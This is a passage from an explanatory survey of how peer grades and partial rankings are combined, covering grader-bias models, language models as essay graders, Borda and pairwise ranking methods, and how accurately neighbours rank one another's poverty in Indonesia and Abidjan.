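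On artificial data the models did very well, and one that pooled a grader's work across exercises needed only four grades per submission to match the plain average of nine. On the real grades they did no better than the plain average. Grade inflation could have hidden differences between the methods, so Sajjadi and colleagues also counted how many pairs of submissions each method put in the wrong order, which inflation does not affect. The models still did no better. Giving them some of the teaching assistants' grades did not help, and using students' exam results to estimate their reliability as graders helped only marginally.

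They considered several explanations. The students had given enough grades, and the models still worked on artificial data that broke their assumptions. The teaching assistants had similar standards, and adding random errors to the benchmark in simulations did not remove the models' advantage. The students' errors were the most likely explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, few students had a bias larger than 0.1, but more than half had a scatter of at least 0.14.

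Averaging six grades had already removed most of the harm that bias could do there, and a rough calculation shows how little bias correction could add. If biases had a standard deviation of 0.05 and random errors one of 0.14, the average of six grades would have a variance of (0.0025 + 0.0196)/6. Removing every bias would cut this variance by about 11% and the typical error by about 6%.

The scatter also did not match the models' assumptions. A bad grade typically came from a student who had missed the mistake in a convincing but wrong algorithm. Some submissions that received zero from a teaching assistant got moderate or high marks from most of their peer graders. A student who understands one exercise may not understand the next, so even 57 grades do not give a fixed reliability that predicts the next error.

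Weighting graders can make grades less accurate when most of a panel misses the same mistake. The one student who finds it gives a lower grade than the others and so looks harsh or inconsistent. In Hamburg, better students gave lower grades on average, which Sajjadi and colleagues attributed to their finding more flaws. Correcting for this as if it were severity made the grades less accurate. In their 2025 review, Paul and colleagues also say that all schemes that weight graders by agreement discount rare but correct judgments.

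The difference between the two courses therefore comes mainly from the kind of work. Students judging a website design may agree about its merits but differ in how strictly they mark, which a bias term can describe, whereas students checking a proof are more likely to differ in whether they understand it. The benchmarks also add to the gap. The Hamburg models were compared with teaching assistants' grades, so errors shared by most students counted against them, while the Coursera test included such errors in the grades it treated as true. It is unclear how much of the one-third improvement would remain in a comparison with staff grades.

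Sajjadi and colleagues also tested whether rankings would do better than scores. When only the peer grades were available, methods that used just the order of the grades did worse than the plain average. On one exercise sheet, students ranked five submissions instead of scoring them, and many said they had put in less effort because ranking was quicker.

### Refinements since 2018

Which part of the model matters also differs between the two courses that Mignemi and colleagues analysed. They compared models by how well each predicted peer grades not used to fit it. At the University of Oviedo in Spain, ten classmates graded the work of each of 108 economics students. Adding a bias for each grader did not improve the predictions, but letting reliability vary improved them greatly. Piech and colleagues' simulations suggest that reliability becomes measurable at about ten grades per student.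 The older model, with reliability tied to the grader's own mark, predicted worse than one that ignored differences between graders.

In the biology course, with about five graders per assignment, allowing for differences between graders also improved the predictions substantially. The more generous students appeared to be more consistent, but this may partly be an effect of the scale, since the average grade was already 5.4 out of 7. The grades of a student who gives nearly everything a 7 have almost no scatter, so a model that rewards consistency will give them more weight, even though they give the organiser almost no information.

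The model in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) allows for students who submit a grade without reading the work. It estimates each student's probability of making an effort on any given submission. When the student makes an effort, the basic model applies. A low-effort grade usually falls near the class average, where it is least likely to look wrong, and occasionally lands anywhere on the scale. Grades that look like guesses count for less.

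Zarkoob and colleagues also treat each reported grade as a rounded version of a finer judgment, because a coarse scale can affect how accurate graders appear. If graders choose whole numbers from 0 to 5 and a submission deserves 3.5, two careful students may give 3 and 4 and appear to disagree by a full point. If it deserves 3.0, both will probably give 3 and appear perfectly accurate.

They tested the model on four offerings of a computer science course on the social effects of computing. In each, about 120 students wrote 11 weekly essays, and four or five classmates graded each essay. Allowing for rounding improved predictions of unseen grades in all four offerings. Allowing for effort helped significantly only in the first two, perhaps because the later ones did more to discourage careless grading. Bias terms were essential. Linking reliability to a student's own grades never helped significantly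 and made predictions worse in two offerings. The refinements changed final grades by only 0.05 to 0.15 points out of 5 on average.

Teaching assistants also graded several hundred essays in each offering, and the whole staff agreed on grades for 60 to 84 training essays. These grades did not fully settle whether the students' grades were inflated overall, because the model estimated a bias for the staff too. If 120 students were all half a point more generous than a few staff members, the model's priors would make harsh staff a more probable explanation than a generous class. An organiser who wants staff grades to define the standard has to fix the staff's bias at zero.

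The evidence that four peers can grade more accurately than a teaching assistant comes from simulated classes. The average error was 0.52 points out of 5 with one grader, 0.41 with four and below 0.2 with 32, compared with 0.48 for a simulated teaching assistant. The simulated graders made independent errors, so the Hamburg problem, where a whole panel misses a mistake, could not occur. More weeks of data made it much easier to tell good graders from bad ones, with the rank correlation between estimated and true reliability rising from 0.6 after one week to 0.9 after eight. But the grades barely improved, because each was still based on four noisy judgments.

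Students may also find a corrected grade hard to accept. If the submission in the worked example had received only the first two grades, 92 and 90, its estimated score would have been about 82, lower than either. After finding that students considered such results unfair, Zarkoob and colleagues added a step that makes each final grade a rounded weighted average of the grades received, where each grader's weight is either zero or at least a tenth. The step changed only 3 to 6% of the grades.

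In *Addressing Bias to Improve Reliability in Peer Review of Programming Coursework*, Bradley used a model that estimated a separate bias and reliability for each student on every rubric criterion. About 160 first-year programmers at Durham University each reviewed three or four pieces of work per assignment. Reviewers sometimes opened the wrong files and graded one student's program under another's name. In the cases that students reported, the model gave these reviewers such low reliability that their grades had almost no effect.

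Bradley measured the gain as a fall in the typical gap between a review and the average for the same work, from 1.57 to 1.16 on a scale of about 12 grades. Fitting a bias for each reviewer could produce much of this fall even if no reviewer had any steady bias. With four reviews per student and four per submission, comparing each review with its submission's average leaves three free deviations per student, and the fitted bias uses up one of them. The squared gaps could therefore fall by up to a third, which would reduce the typical gap to about 1.28. The measured fall is larger, but without staff grades it shows only that the adjusted reviews agree better with one another.

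A simpler approach is to have students grade sample work that staff have already graded, and give more weight to the peer grades given by those who do well. In their review, Paul and colleagues cite LearnEval, a system in which this raised the correlation between peer and instructor grades from 0.19 to 0.72. They also cite García-Martínez and colleagues, who weighted students by their engagement and performance in a philosophy course and raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.77. The review found no weighting method that was best everywhere.

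### Language models as graders

A language model can grade every submission in a course, so the organiser has far more data on its errors than on any student's. In *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science*, Impey, Wenger and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4, an early model by current standards, with peer graders on 120 answers from three Coursera courses on astronomy and related subjects. An instructor graded the answers without seeing the other marks, and GPT-4 graded them using the instructor's rubric and model answers. The peer grade was the median of three or four classmates' marks.

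| Course | Peers: average gap from instructor | Peers: scatter | GPT-4: average gap from instructor | GPT-4: scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | +7 | 26 | +1 | 15 |
| Astrobiology | +9 | 20 | +2 | 17 |
| History and philosophy of astronomy | +22 | 27 | +8 | 22 |

The figures are percentages of full marks. GPT-4's grades were closer to the instructor's than the classmates' were in all three courses, and they varied less, but without the rubric they were no closer than the classmates'. The sample probably exaggerates how much peer grades vary. Most students in these courses had received full marks, so Impey and colleagues chose answers that covered the range of peer grades, which overrepresents unusual grades. A model that uses only peer grades cannot detect errors like the 22-point inflation in the history course.

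Newer models are not necessarily closer to human graders. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects marked out of 100. All seven were harsher on average, by 6.3 to 48.1 points. The harshest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, had an average absolute error equal to its bias, so it never marked a project above the teaching assistant's grade. The models used a slightly different rubric and had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain part of the gap.

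Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had the smallest bias of the seven models, grading projects 6.3 points too low on average, but it also had the lowest correlation with the teaching assistants, 0.46. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 graded 41.2 points too low but had the highest correlation, 0.74. An organiser with some staff-graded projects could remove most of Opus's error by adding a constant to its grades, but this would not correct Haiku's ordering of the projects.

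The direction of the bias also varies. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people. An organiser therefore has to measure a model's bias on the assignment being graded. Zarkoob and colleagues suggest adding an automatic grader to a peer-grading model as another "unbiased signal", but a language model would fit that description only after this check.

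A language model's errors may still coincide with the students'. One astrobiology answer in Impey and colleagues' sample was unusually long, rambling and largely wrong. Classmates gave it full marks, and GPT-4 also scored it far above the instructor's grade. A precision-weighted average of the two scores would have produced a high grade with a small margin of error.

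## How errors spread when rankings are combined

Correcting for a grader's generosity takes a statistical model and enough grades to fit it. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking graders to rank essays instead of scoring them, because a ranking stays the same however generous one grader or the whole class is. Graders can still misjudge which essay is better, though, and combining many short rankings can add mistakes that no grader made.

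### What an order keeps and loses

Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014), in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, give two reasons for asking students to rank rather than score. Students have little practice in judging classmates' work in absolute terms, and a student who wants to look good by comparison can give everybody a low score. Students can't do this with a ranking, because somebody has to come first. Olckers and Walsh base the choice of method on what raters know. Raters can nominate if they can only tell worthy candidates from unworthy ones, rank if they can tell which of two is better, and score if they also know how much better.

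A ranking does not show how good the work is or how far apart the items are. A student who ranks five weak essays must put one of them first, and the result looks the same as a ranking of five excellent essays. An essay worth 60 should score about 60 whichever essays it is graded with, but its rank depends on the other essays in the set. Most of the difficulty in combining partial rankings comes from this dependence.

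### Two models of a mistaken ranking

In the simpler model of ranking error, each rater sees a blurred version of the truth. Dupas and colleagues write the value that rater k sees for household i as

$$\tilde{y}_i^k = y_i + \varepsilon_i^k$$

where y is the true value and ε is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The rater then ranks households by the blurred values. If the errors are normal, the probability of reversing two households whose true values differ by d is Φ(−d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

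Suppose the logarithms of income in a village have a standard deviation of 1 and σ is 0.5. A rater will reverse two households one unit apart about 8% of the time, and two households two units apart about 0.25% of the time. In a village of 30, households next to each other near the middle of the income order are typically less than a tenth of a unit apart, and the rater will reverse them about 45% of the time.

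The other model is named after the statistician Colin Mallows, although Caragiannis and colleagues trace it to Condorcet in the 18th century. The rater compares every pair of items and orders each pair correctly with probability q. If the answers contain a cycle, the rater starts again. With q = 1 the rater always reports the true order, and with q = ½ the order is random. A ranking that reverses d pairs has a probability proportional to φ^d, where the dispersion parameter φ = (1 − q)/q ranges from 0 for perfect knowledge to 1 for a random order.

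For three items and q = 0.8, φ is 0.25. The true order has weight 1, the two orders with one reversed pair have weight 0.25 each, the two with two reversed pairs have 0.0625 each, and the fully reversed order has about 0.016. The rater therefore reports the true order 61% of the time and the fully reversed one 1% of the time. The rater ranks the best item above the middle one 80% of the time and above the worst one 91% of the time.

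In the blurred-view model, a pair is harder to order when its values are closer, so raters order two families with nearly equal incomes almost at random. In the Mallows model only positions matter, so the two poorest families are equally easy to confuse whether their incomes differ by 1% or by half. The blurred-view model is therefore more realistic for poverty. The Mallows model is convenient, however, because if all raters share the same φ, the most probable true order is the one that reverses the fewest of their comparisons in total. This is called the Kemeny order. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) note in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that computing it is intractable for long lists, which is one reason why organisers use simpler methods.

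Both models also assume that raters err independently. Neither accounts for a mistake shared by most of a village, and none of the methods below can remove it.

### Averaging ranks

The Borda count is the average of the ranks that an item receives. It works well if every rater ranks every item. When raters rank only some of the items, it can fail even if every rater is truthful and makes no mistakes.

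Dupas and colleagues show this with six households, here called A to F from poorest to richest. Rater X ranks all six correctly. Rater Y knows only E and F and ranks them correctly, E first and F second. E's average rank is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as C's, and F's is (6 + 2)/2 = 4, the same as D's. E, the second-richest household, now appears poorer than D and level with C because Y knew only the two richest households.

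Part of the distortion comes from the length of the lists. Nobody on a list of two can have a rank above 2, so a short list pulls every household on it towards the poor end. Dividing each rank by one more than the number of households on its list puts short and long lists on the same scale. E's normalised ranks are then 5/7 and 1/3, which average 0.52, and F's average is 0.76. This breaks the ties, but D, at 4/7 or 0.57, still appears richer than E.

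Normalising fails more plainly when groups of raters know different parts of the village. Suppose the true order from poorest to richest is A, B, C, D, E. Some raters rank only A, B and C, and others rank only C, D and E, all correctly. B and D are each in the middle of a list, so both have a normalised rank of ½, even though D is richer. C is the richest on the first list and the poorest on the second, so its average depends on how many raters of each kind the organiser found. C wrongly appears richer than D if more raters ranked the first list, and poorer than B if more ranked the second.

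### Linking comparisons into chains

In both examples the reports contain enough information to recover the true order. Every rater who compared C with D said D was richer, and every rater who compared B with C said C was richer, so D must be richer than B even though nobody compared D with B. Dupas and colleagues propose a pairwise method that applies this reasoning to a whole village.

For each pair of households, the organiser calculates the share of raters who ranked one above the other, counting only raters who ranked both. If more than half put D above C, the organiser draws an arrow from C to D. The organiser then finds every household that can be reached from another by following arrows, which is called the transitive closure. A computer does this by storing the arrows as a table of zeros and ones and repeatedly multiplying the table by itself to find chains of two arrows, then three,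 and so on. Each household is ranked by the number of households below it minus the number above it.

If raters make no mistakes, this method recovers the full order as long as at least one rater has compared each pair of households that are adjacent in the true order. The number of raters and how they came to know the households do not matter. If any adjacent pair was never compared, the result contains ties, so the organiser can see that information is missing. Averaging ranks nearly always produces a complete order, so the organiser cannot see this.

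It takes many more raters to cover every pair of households than to cover every household. If each rater knows a random 10% of the households, about 44 raters give a 99% chance that at least one of them ranks a given household, but it takes about 460 to give the same chance that at least one compares a given pair.

Mistakes cause a different problem, because one wrong comparison can spread along the chains. In another example from Dupas and colleagues, X correctly ranks three of five households, from poorest to richest, as A, B, C. Y ranks four of them as C, D, B, E, wrongly placing B above C and D. X ranks C as richer than B, while Y ranks D as richer than C and B as richer than D, so the combined rankings form a cycle.

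| Method | Order, from poorest to richest |
|---|---|
| True order | A, B, C, D, E |
| Average of normalised ranks | A, D, C, B, E |
| Pairwise, keeping every reported comparison | A, then B, C and D tied, then E |
| Pairwise, keeping only majority comparisons | A, C, D, B, E |

Averaging reverses the middle of the order and gives no sign of the error. The pairwise method that keeps every comparison ties the three households in the cycle, which fairly summarizes two contradictory reports. But the tie depends on drawing arrows in both directions between B and C, where X and Y disagree. Under the majority rule, a one-to-one split produces no arrow, so the cycle disappears and the method returns a complete but wrong order, much as averaging does. With so few raters, the absence of ties is weak evidence that the order is right.

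Cycles become more of a problem as the list grows, because a mistake can spread through more chains of comparisons. Dupas and colleagues tested the methods on a business plan competition in Ethiopia, where 85 loan officers judged 916 applications, about 50 each. Pairwise majority voting tied all 916. Averaging normalised ranks gave nearly every applicant a separate place, but these places were much less precise than they looked. When Dupas and colleagues repeatedly drew new panels at random from the same officers, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the order, about 64% of the recomputed ranks were more than 50 places from the original.

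One remedy is to drop arrows that rest on too little evidence. Suppose the organiser starts with no opinion about a pair. One report then makes it 75% probable that most raters would agree with it, two matching reports make it 87.5% probable and three make it 94%. An organiser who wants a probability of at least 90% would therefore need three unanimous raters before drawing an arrow. Another version of the method uses the average number of places between two households instead of a vote, and drops the arrow if that gap could easily be due to chance. In the Ethiopian competition, this version separated most applicants again. However, dropping weak arrows also removes correct ones. In Abidjan, where just over half of the compared pairs had a single report, a strict threshold would leave very few arrows.

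### Fitting scores to comparisons

HodgeRank, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced, gives each item a score and chooses the scores so that the differences between them match the reported comparisons as closely as possible. For each pair, Y is the average of the reports, counting +1 from each rater who put i above j and −1 from each rater who put i below j. The scores minimise

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} \big((s_i - s_j) - Y_{ij}\big)^2$$

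over all the pairs that somebody compared. The method handles missing comparisons, needs no assumption about how errors arise, and gives the same order as the Borda count when everybody ranks everything. In the example where some raters know only A, B and C and others only C, D and E, it recovers the true order, however many raters there are of each kind.

For the contradictory reports from X and Y, the scores for A to E are −1, 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 1. These scores still give the wrong order, but they show that the unreliable part is the order of B, C and D, which lie within 0.4 of one another. A and E are at least 0.8 away from all three.

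The mismatch left after the fit measures how far the reports are from forming a consistent order. Bloch and Olckers (2021), in *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice*, divide it by the sum of the squared Y values to get the cycle ratio. If the only reports are that B is above A, C above B and D above C, the scores match them exactly and the ratio is 0. If B, C and D instead form a cycle and all rank above A, the ratio is 0.75, because the scores match only one of the four comparisons. If all four households form a single cycle, the ratio is 1.

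Jiang and colleagues also divide the mismatch into cycles of three items and longer cycles. Many three-item cycles and few longer ones usually mean that the order is unreliable among close neighbours but reliable between items further apart. They warn that a cycle is not necessarily an error. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each voter is consistent, and a single person who judges by several criteria can also produce a cycle.

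Bloch and Olckers, who use HodgeRank in a rule for choosing aid recipients, calculated the cycle ratio for 423 of the Indonesian hamlets that Alatas and colleagues had studied. In each, nine households had ranked one another. Most hamlets had a ratio of around 0.15, but ten had ratios above 0.3. In those ten, an average of 25% of the possible social links between households existed, compared with 70% in the other hamlets. Villagers who know few of the others probably guess more often, and where fewer people report on each pair, a wrong guess is less likely to be outvoted.

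The typical figure of 0.15 is harder to interpret than it looks, because a ratio above zero does not prove that the reports contain cycles. If three households have a unanimous order, all three Y values are 1. But scores that put B one unit above A and C one unit above B would put C two units above A. The best fit leaves a ratio of 1/9. For m households that everybody ranks in the same order, the same calculation gives

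$$\frac{m-2}{3m}$$

which is 0.26 for nine households. Perfect agreement would therefore give a *higher* ratio than most of the hamlets had. Some disagreement can lower it. If raters split three to one on A against B and on B against C but agree unanimously on A against C, the Y values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the ratio is exactly zero.

Bloch and Olckers mention that part of the ratio may come from such weights, and the calculation suggests that most of it could. A ratio of 0.15 is therefore possible even when the reports contain no cycles, so the ten hamlets above 0.3 are more informative. A low ratio also does not show that the reports are accurate, since raters who all make the same mistake produce no cycles.

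### Which method holds up

Dupas and colleagues compared averaging normalised ranks with pairwise majority voting in simulated villages of 30 households and nine raters. Log income had a standard deviation of 1, and raters observed it with errors whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.9. Each rater knew between 10% and 70% of the households. These were chosen at random in one set of simulations and were next to one another in the income order in the other, as might happen in a city where people mostly know neighbours of similar means.

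The table converts some of the results into places in the ranking of 30 households. Households that nobody ranked count as being in the middle. Putting every household in the middle, which requires no information, gives a typical error of 8.7 places.

| Households each rater knows | Rater error | Random selection: pairwise | Random selection: normalised ranks | Similar incomes: pairwise | Similar incomes: normalised ranks |
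|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

When raters knew a random selection of households, the pairwise method did better than averaging in 10 of the 20 settings, all with fairly small errors. When they knew households with similar incomes, it did better in 18 of 20. Both methods did worst in the third row from the bottom. In the first row, raters made no mistakes and each knew six households with similar incomes, yet averaging produced an order that was worse than having no information. Which households raters know can therefore do more damage than their errors.

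The pairwise method could probably do better than these figures, since the simulations used its simplest version, without the tests that remove weak arrows. Dupas and colleagues also simulated raters who reported the income they saw, and averaging these reports beat both ranking methods in nearly every setting. This comparison favors scores over rankings because the simulated raters had no steady bias, which is the one error that rankings remove.

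Dupas and colleagues advise never using raw Borda counts on partial rankings, since normalising the ranks requires no extra data. Even in Indonesia, where most raters ranked every household they were asked about, the uncertainty around each household's place covered 49% of the possible range with raw Borda counts and 36% with normalised ranks. When not everyone can rank everything, the researchers say organisers should control who ranks whom, ideally so that every pair appears on the same number of lists, or at least assign households at random. If raters choose whom to rank, the researchers recommend the pairwise method. They also advise organisers to publish the uncertainty around each place.

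### Ranking essays in a large course

A large course can meet the conditions that neighbourhoods usually cannot, because the organiser decides who grades what. Every student can receive the same number of essays, k, chosen at random, and every essay can go to k students. All lists then have the same length, so normalising changes nothing and the raw Borda count is safe.

*How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2016) shows that, if students rank perfectly, adding up ranks is the best of all rules that sort papers by the set of ranks each one received. An essay's rank on one list gives the number of the other k − 1 essays that were better. The sum of its k ranks therefore gives the number of k(k − 1) randomly chosen essays that were better, which is everything the reports reveal about the essay's place in the class. With k = 6, the essay is compared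 with 30 randomly chosen essays. For an essay in the middle of the class, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about nine places in a class of a hundred.

An organiser can be certain of the whole order only if every pair of essays appears together on some list. This requires k(k − 1) to be at least the class size minus one, or 33 essays each for 1,000 students. The 2014 paper shows that a mostly correct order requires far fewer essays per student, and that the share of pairs in the right order depends on k and hardly at all on class size. In simulations with about 1,000 students who ranked perfectly, the Borda count put 83% of pairs in the right order with k = 3, 92% with k = 6 and 96% with k = 12. Doubling k therefore roughly halves the share of pairs in the wrong order. The accompanying mathematical guarantee is much weaker, and is not useful for lists shorter than about 50 essays.

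How the organiser distributes the essays matters as much as how many each student reads. If students work in closed groups of six, with everyone in a group ranking the same six essays, the share of essay pairs in the right order falls from 92% to 82%, because the best essay in a weak group gets the same score as the best in a strong one.

The simulations also show the same trade-off between averaging and chaining. Caragiannis and colleagues tested a method that takes students' lists in a random order and accepts each comparison unless it contradicts those already accepted. With k = 8 and students who made no errors, this method ordered 97% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% for Borda. When the students' probability of judging a pair correctly ranged from 50% to 100%, as in the Mallows model, Borda fell to 88% and the chaining method to 74%. Giving better students more weight did not significantly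 improve the results, which Caragiannis and colleagues attribute to the small number of essays per student.

The 2016 paper used measured errors instead of assumed ones. The researchers wrote answers of varying quality to a three-question exam and combined them into exam papers, and 136 students on their computational complexity course each ranked six. Within each set of six, a paper that was better than another on one question was never worse on a different one, so there was no doubt about the correct order. Students still put the best paper first only 46% of the time and in the bottom half 17% of the time. They put the worst paper last 52% of the time.

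Caragiannis and colleagues then simulated a class of 10,000 students who each ranked six papers. The students' errors followed either the Mallows model or the pattern from this experiment.

| Simulated students | All pairs in the right order | Pairs at least 5% of the class apart | Pairs that include a top-10% paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 92.0% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Mallows model | 84.4% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
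| Errors as in the experiment | 79.6% | 82.4% | 87.2% |

These results are for the Borda count. A random order would get half the pairs right, so 80% is about three-fifths of the way from a random order to a perfect one. Real students' rankings were noisier than those from the Mallows model, in which each student's probability of judging a pair correctly was again between 50% and 100%.

Rules tailored to the error pattern improved little on the Borda count, raising 79.6% to 80.1% for the students' errors and 84.4% to 85.2% for the Mallows model. Some would also be hard to defend to a class because they let a paper gain from a worse ranking. Under the Mallows model, the best rule puts a paper with five first places and one last place above a paper with five first places and one second place. This is logical because a student who ranks the paper second has probably seen a better one, while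 a last place for a paper that everyone else put first mostly shows that one student ranks badly. The Borda count never rewards a worse ranking, and it scores less than one percentage point lower.

The 80% also depends on the simulation's assumption that students err independently. This assumption rules out shared errors like those in the Hamburg algorithms course, where most of a panel could miss the same mistake.

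## What neighbours know about each other's poverty

Caragiannis and colleagues could measure their students' ranking errors because they had written the exam papers and knew the right order. Nobody knows the right order of a village's households from poorest to richest, so researchers can only compare neighbours' rankings with surveys and with one another. The largest collection of such rankings comes from Indonesian hamlets where villagers later helped choose who would get a one-time payment.

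### Ignorance and error in Indonesia

In November and December 2008, before anyone had announced the payment, interviewers visited 640 hamlets, about 30% of them urban, in three provinces. In each hamlet they picked eight households at random, added the hamlet head's household, and asked each of the nine to rank the other eight from "most well-off" to "poorest". The raters had no money at stake yet, so most of their mistakes were probably honest.

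Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Network Structure and the Aggregation of Information*, checked the rankings from 631 of these hamlets against two benchmarks. One was spending per person, from a 28-question survey, and the other was each household's own view of where it stood on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. Eight households form 28 pairs, and a rater's error rate is the share of pairs that the rater failed to put in the same order as the benchmark.

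| | Spending per person | Household's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, counting "don't know" as an error | 52% | 46% |
| Error rate among the pairs that raters did order | 36% | 27% |

The 52% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin only because it counts every "don't know" as a mistake. Raters gave that answer 19% of the time. Not knowing one household leaves seven of the 28 pairs unordered, and the two rows of the table together imply that raters left about a quarter of all pairs unordered. If they had tossed a coin for those pairs, the error rate measured against spending would have been about 40%.

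Dupas and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found fewer missing answers. The average rater placed 7.4 households, and three-quarters of raters placed exactly eight. The two teams must have counted missing answers differently, but both sets of figures show that most villagers were willing to rank most of their neighbours. Their rankings were still inaccurate, with more than a third of the pairs in a different order from the spending survey.

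Errors in the survey account for some of that third. Suppose the survey ranks 85% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the villagers'. Villagers who rank 70% of pairs correctly would then agree with the survey on 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 64% of pairs, which is the observed figure. The survey's real accuracy is unknown, so 70% is only an illustration. It suggests that neighbours know somewhat more than the raw error rate implies, though still much less than organisers of community-based targeting might hope.

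The error rate also varied widely between hamlets. In the best 5%, it was about 25% or lower when measured against spending, even with every "don't know" counted as a mistake. The national average is therefore a poor guide to what an organiser will find in a particular place.

### How a rater's connections matter

Villagers learn about one another partly by talking. Alatas and colleagues mapped each hamlet's social network by linking households that were related or belonged to the same group, such as a farmers' association. On average, a household had about eight links, and two households connected directly or through others were about two links apart.

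Well-connected raters made fewer mistakes. Having five more links, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with an error rate about 5 percentage points lower when measured against spending, and with about 6 points fewer "don't know" answers. Most of the difference in errors was between hamlets; among raters in the same hamlet, five more links were associated with an error rate only 1.4 points lower.

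Raters were also better at ranking people close to them, and were 2.5 to 3.8 points less likely to misorder two direct contacts than two households three steps away. Within hamlets the difference fell to about 1.5 points, and it was no longer detectable when the researchers compared one rater's answers about close and distant households. An organiser would gain little by searching each hamlet for its best-connected residents. The researchers warn that these are associations, since sociable people may differ in other ways that affect what they know.

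The pattern is similar for whole hamlets. The researchers compared pairs of hamlets in which one had more links per household throughout the distribution, from its least connected residents to its most connected. Their estimates imply that the better-connected hamlet had the lower error rate in 57 to 59% of these pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

To explain these patterns, they built a model in which news about a household's wealth passes from neighbour to neighbour. Each retelling adds noise, and the news gets older on the way. People who hear news that is too unreliable don't repeat it, and say they don't know. When they fitted the model to the data, the noise added by each retelling had a variance equal to 9.7% of the variance of wealth. At the average distance between two households, this comes to about 20%. Beyond about four steps, people no longer pass the news on.

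That much noise explains only part of the errors. If wealth and noise are both normally distributed, a rater whose noise variance is 20% of the variance in wealth would misorder about 13% of randomly chosen pairs, whereas the real raters misordered 36%. Outdated information can account for some of the remaining errors, because wealth changes as news of it spreads. Survey errors and the villagers' own ideas of what makes a household poor must also account for some.

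### How closely Indonesian raters agree

Raters' agreement with one another is separate from their agreement with a survey. Dupas and colleagues put each household's ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of raters' ranks around the household's average was 0.137, compared with 0.252 for all ranks in the sample. Disagreement between raters therefore made up about 30% of the variation in ranks, by the squared ratio of these figures. The other 70% was differences between households that the raters broadly agreed on.

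Averaging over seven or eight raters per household removes much of this disagreement, but the final order is still imprecise. The uncertainty around each household's rank is 36% to 49%, or three or four places in a group of nine. Recomputing the order with new panels drawn from the same raters moved 34% to 48% of the ranks by more than one place. A programme that pays the three poorest of nine households would often have paid different households if it had asked different neighbours.

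The choice of combination method hardly affected accuracy. All six methods the researchers tried gave orders whose rank correlation with spending per person was between 0.34 and 0.37. If the underlying quantities are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.37 means that about 63% of pairs are in the right order. Individual raters correctly ordered 64% of the pairs they were willing to order.

Averaging seven or eight lists should have done better than that if the raters' errors were independent. The comparison is not exact, because the combined order also includes households that many raters didn't know, but it suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from errors the raters share or from the survey.

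When Bloch and Olckers used these individual rankings to choose aid recipients, the combined rankings nonetheless targeted the poor about as well as the village meetings in the same experiment. An organiser who cannot gather a whole hamlet may therefore lose little by asking people separately.

### Neighbours in Abidjan

In March 2020, Dupas and colleagues tested whether rankings by neighbours would work in a city. They studied 34 poor areas in and around Abidjan, 20 of them urban slums and 14 villages on the city's edge. In most areas, enumerators listed 14 consecutive dwellings, so the households to be ranked lived almost next door to each other. The team then asked 507 people to name the neighbours they knew and order them from poorest to richest. Most of these raters lived in or near the listed dwellings, and 70 were local traders and shopkeepers.

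Interviewers required everyone to list at least five neighbours, and people listed 5.75 on average. The researchers dropped names that did not match any household on their household list. This left 146 raters who had placed only one household, which gives no comparison between households, and another 294 who had placed 3.8 on average.

| | Indonesian hamlets | Abidjan areas |
|---|---|---|
| Households each rater was asked to place | 8 | up to 14 |
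| Households placed per usable rater | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters per ranked household | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Recomputed ranks more than one place off | 34–48% | 70–81% |
| Rank correlation with a survey measure | 0.34–0.37 | 0.05–0.12 |

If everybody had ranked all 14 households, the team would have had 46,137 comparisons, but it collected 1,820 (3.9%). Raters compared 27% of the possible pairs of households, and nobody ranked 24% of the households. These figures somewhat understate what residents know, because the researchers couldn't match some names, but unmatched names alone can't explain a gap this large.

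An earlier version of the paper, *Eliciting Poverty Rankings from Urban or Rural Neighbors* (Dupas, Fafchamps and Houeix, 2023), describes the order the researchers got in each area by linking the comparisons into chains. Four areas yielded only two or three pairs of households. In 13 others, the order split into separate pieces, and households in different pieces could not be compared. Only 14 areas had a single connected order with at least five households, and six of those contained cycles. In one of the six, all but two households were in cycles.

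Raters who compared the same pair often disagreed. The 2023 version reports that they were unanimous on 38% of such pairs, and the 2026 version reports 24%. These pairs had three or four raters on average. If raters had guessed at random, three would have been unanimous a quarter of the time and four an eighth of the time, so even 38% is weak agreement. Only 9% of raters told the interviewers that they were uncertain about their ranking, so asking people how sure they were would not have identified the bad reports.

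The researchers also compared the rankings with two indices that predict a household's poverty from facts such as its housing, possessions and size. One was the Ivorian government's index, and the other used ten standard questions. Raters put 52.5% of pairs in the same order as the government index and 55.8% in the same order as the ten-question one. These shares come from only a few hundred comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 2 or 3 percentage points, and the 52.5% could easily be due to chance. The combined rankings did no better. Their correlations were between 0.05 and 0.12 with the government index and close to zero with food spending per person, and none was statistically significant.

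The indices are imperfect benchmarks, but they are more accurate than the raters. They put 71% and 69% of pairs in the same order as spending per person did. To reproduce the raters' accuracy in a simulation, Dupas and colleagues had to give the raters errors whose standard deviation was at least 7.5 times that of the government index, or 3.5 times that of the ten-question index. By comparison, the gossip noise in the Indonesian model has a standard deviation a little under half that of wealth.

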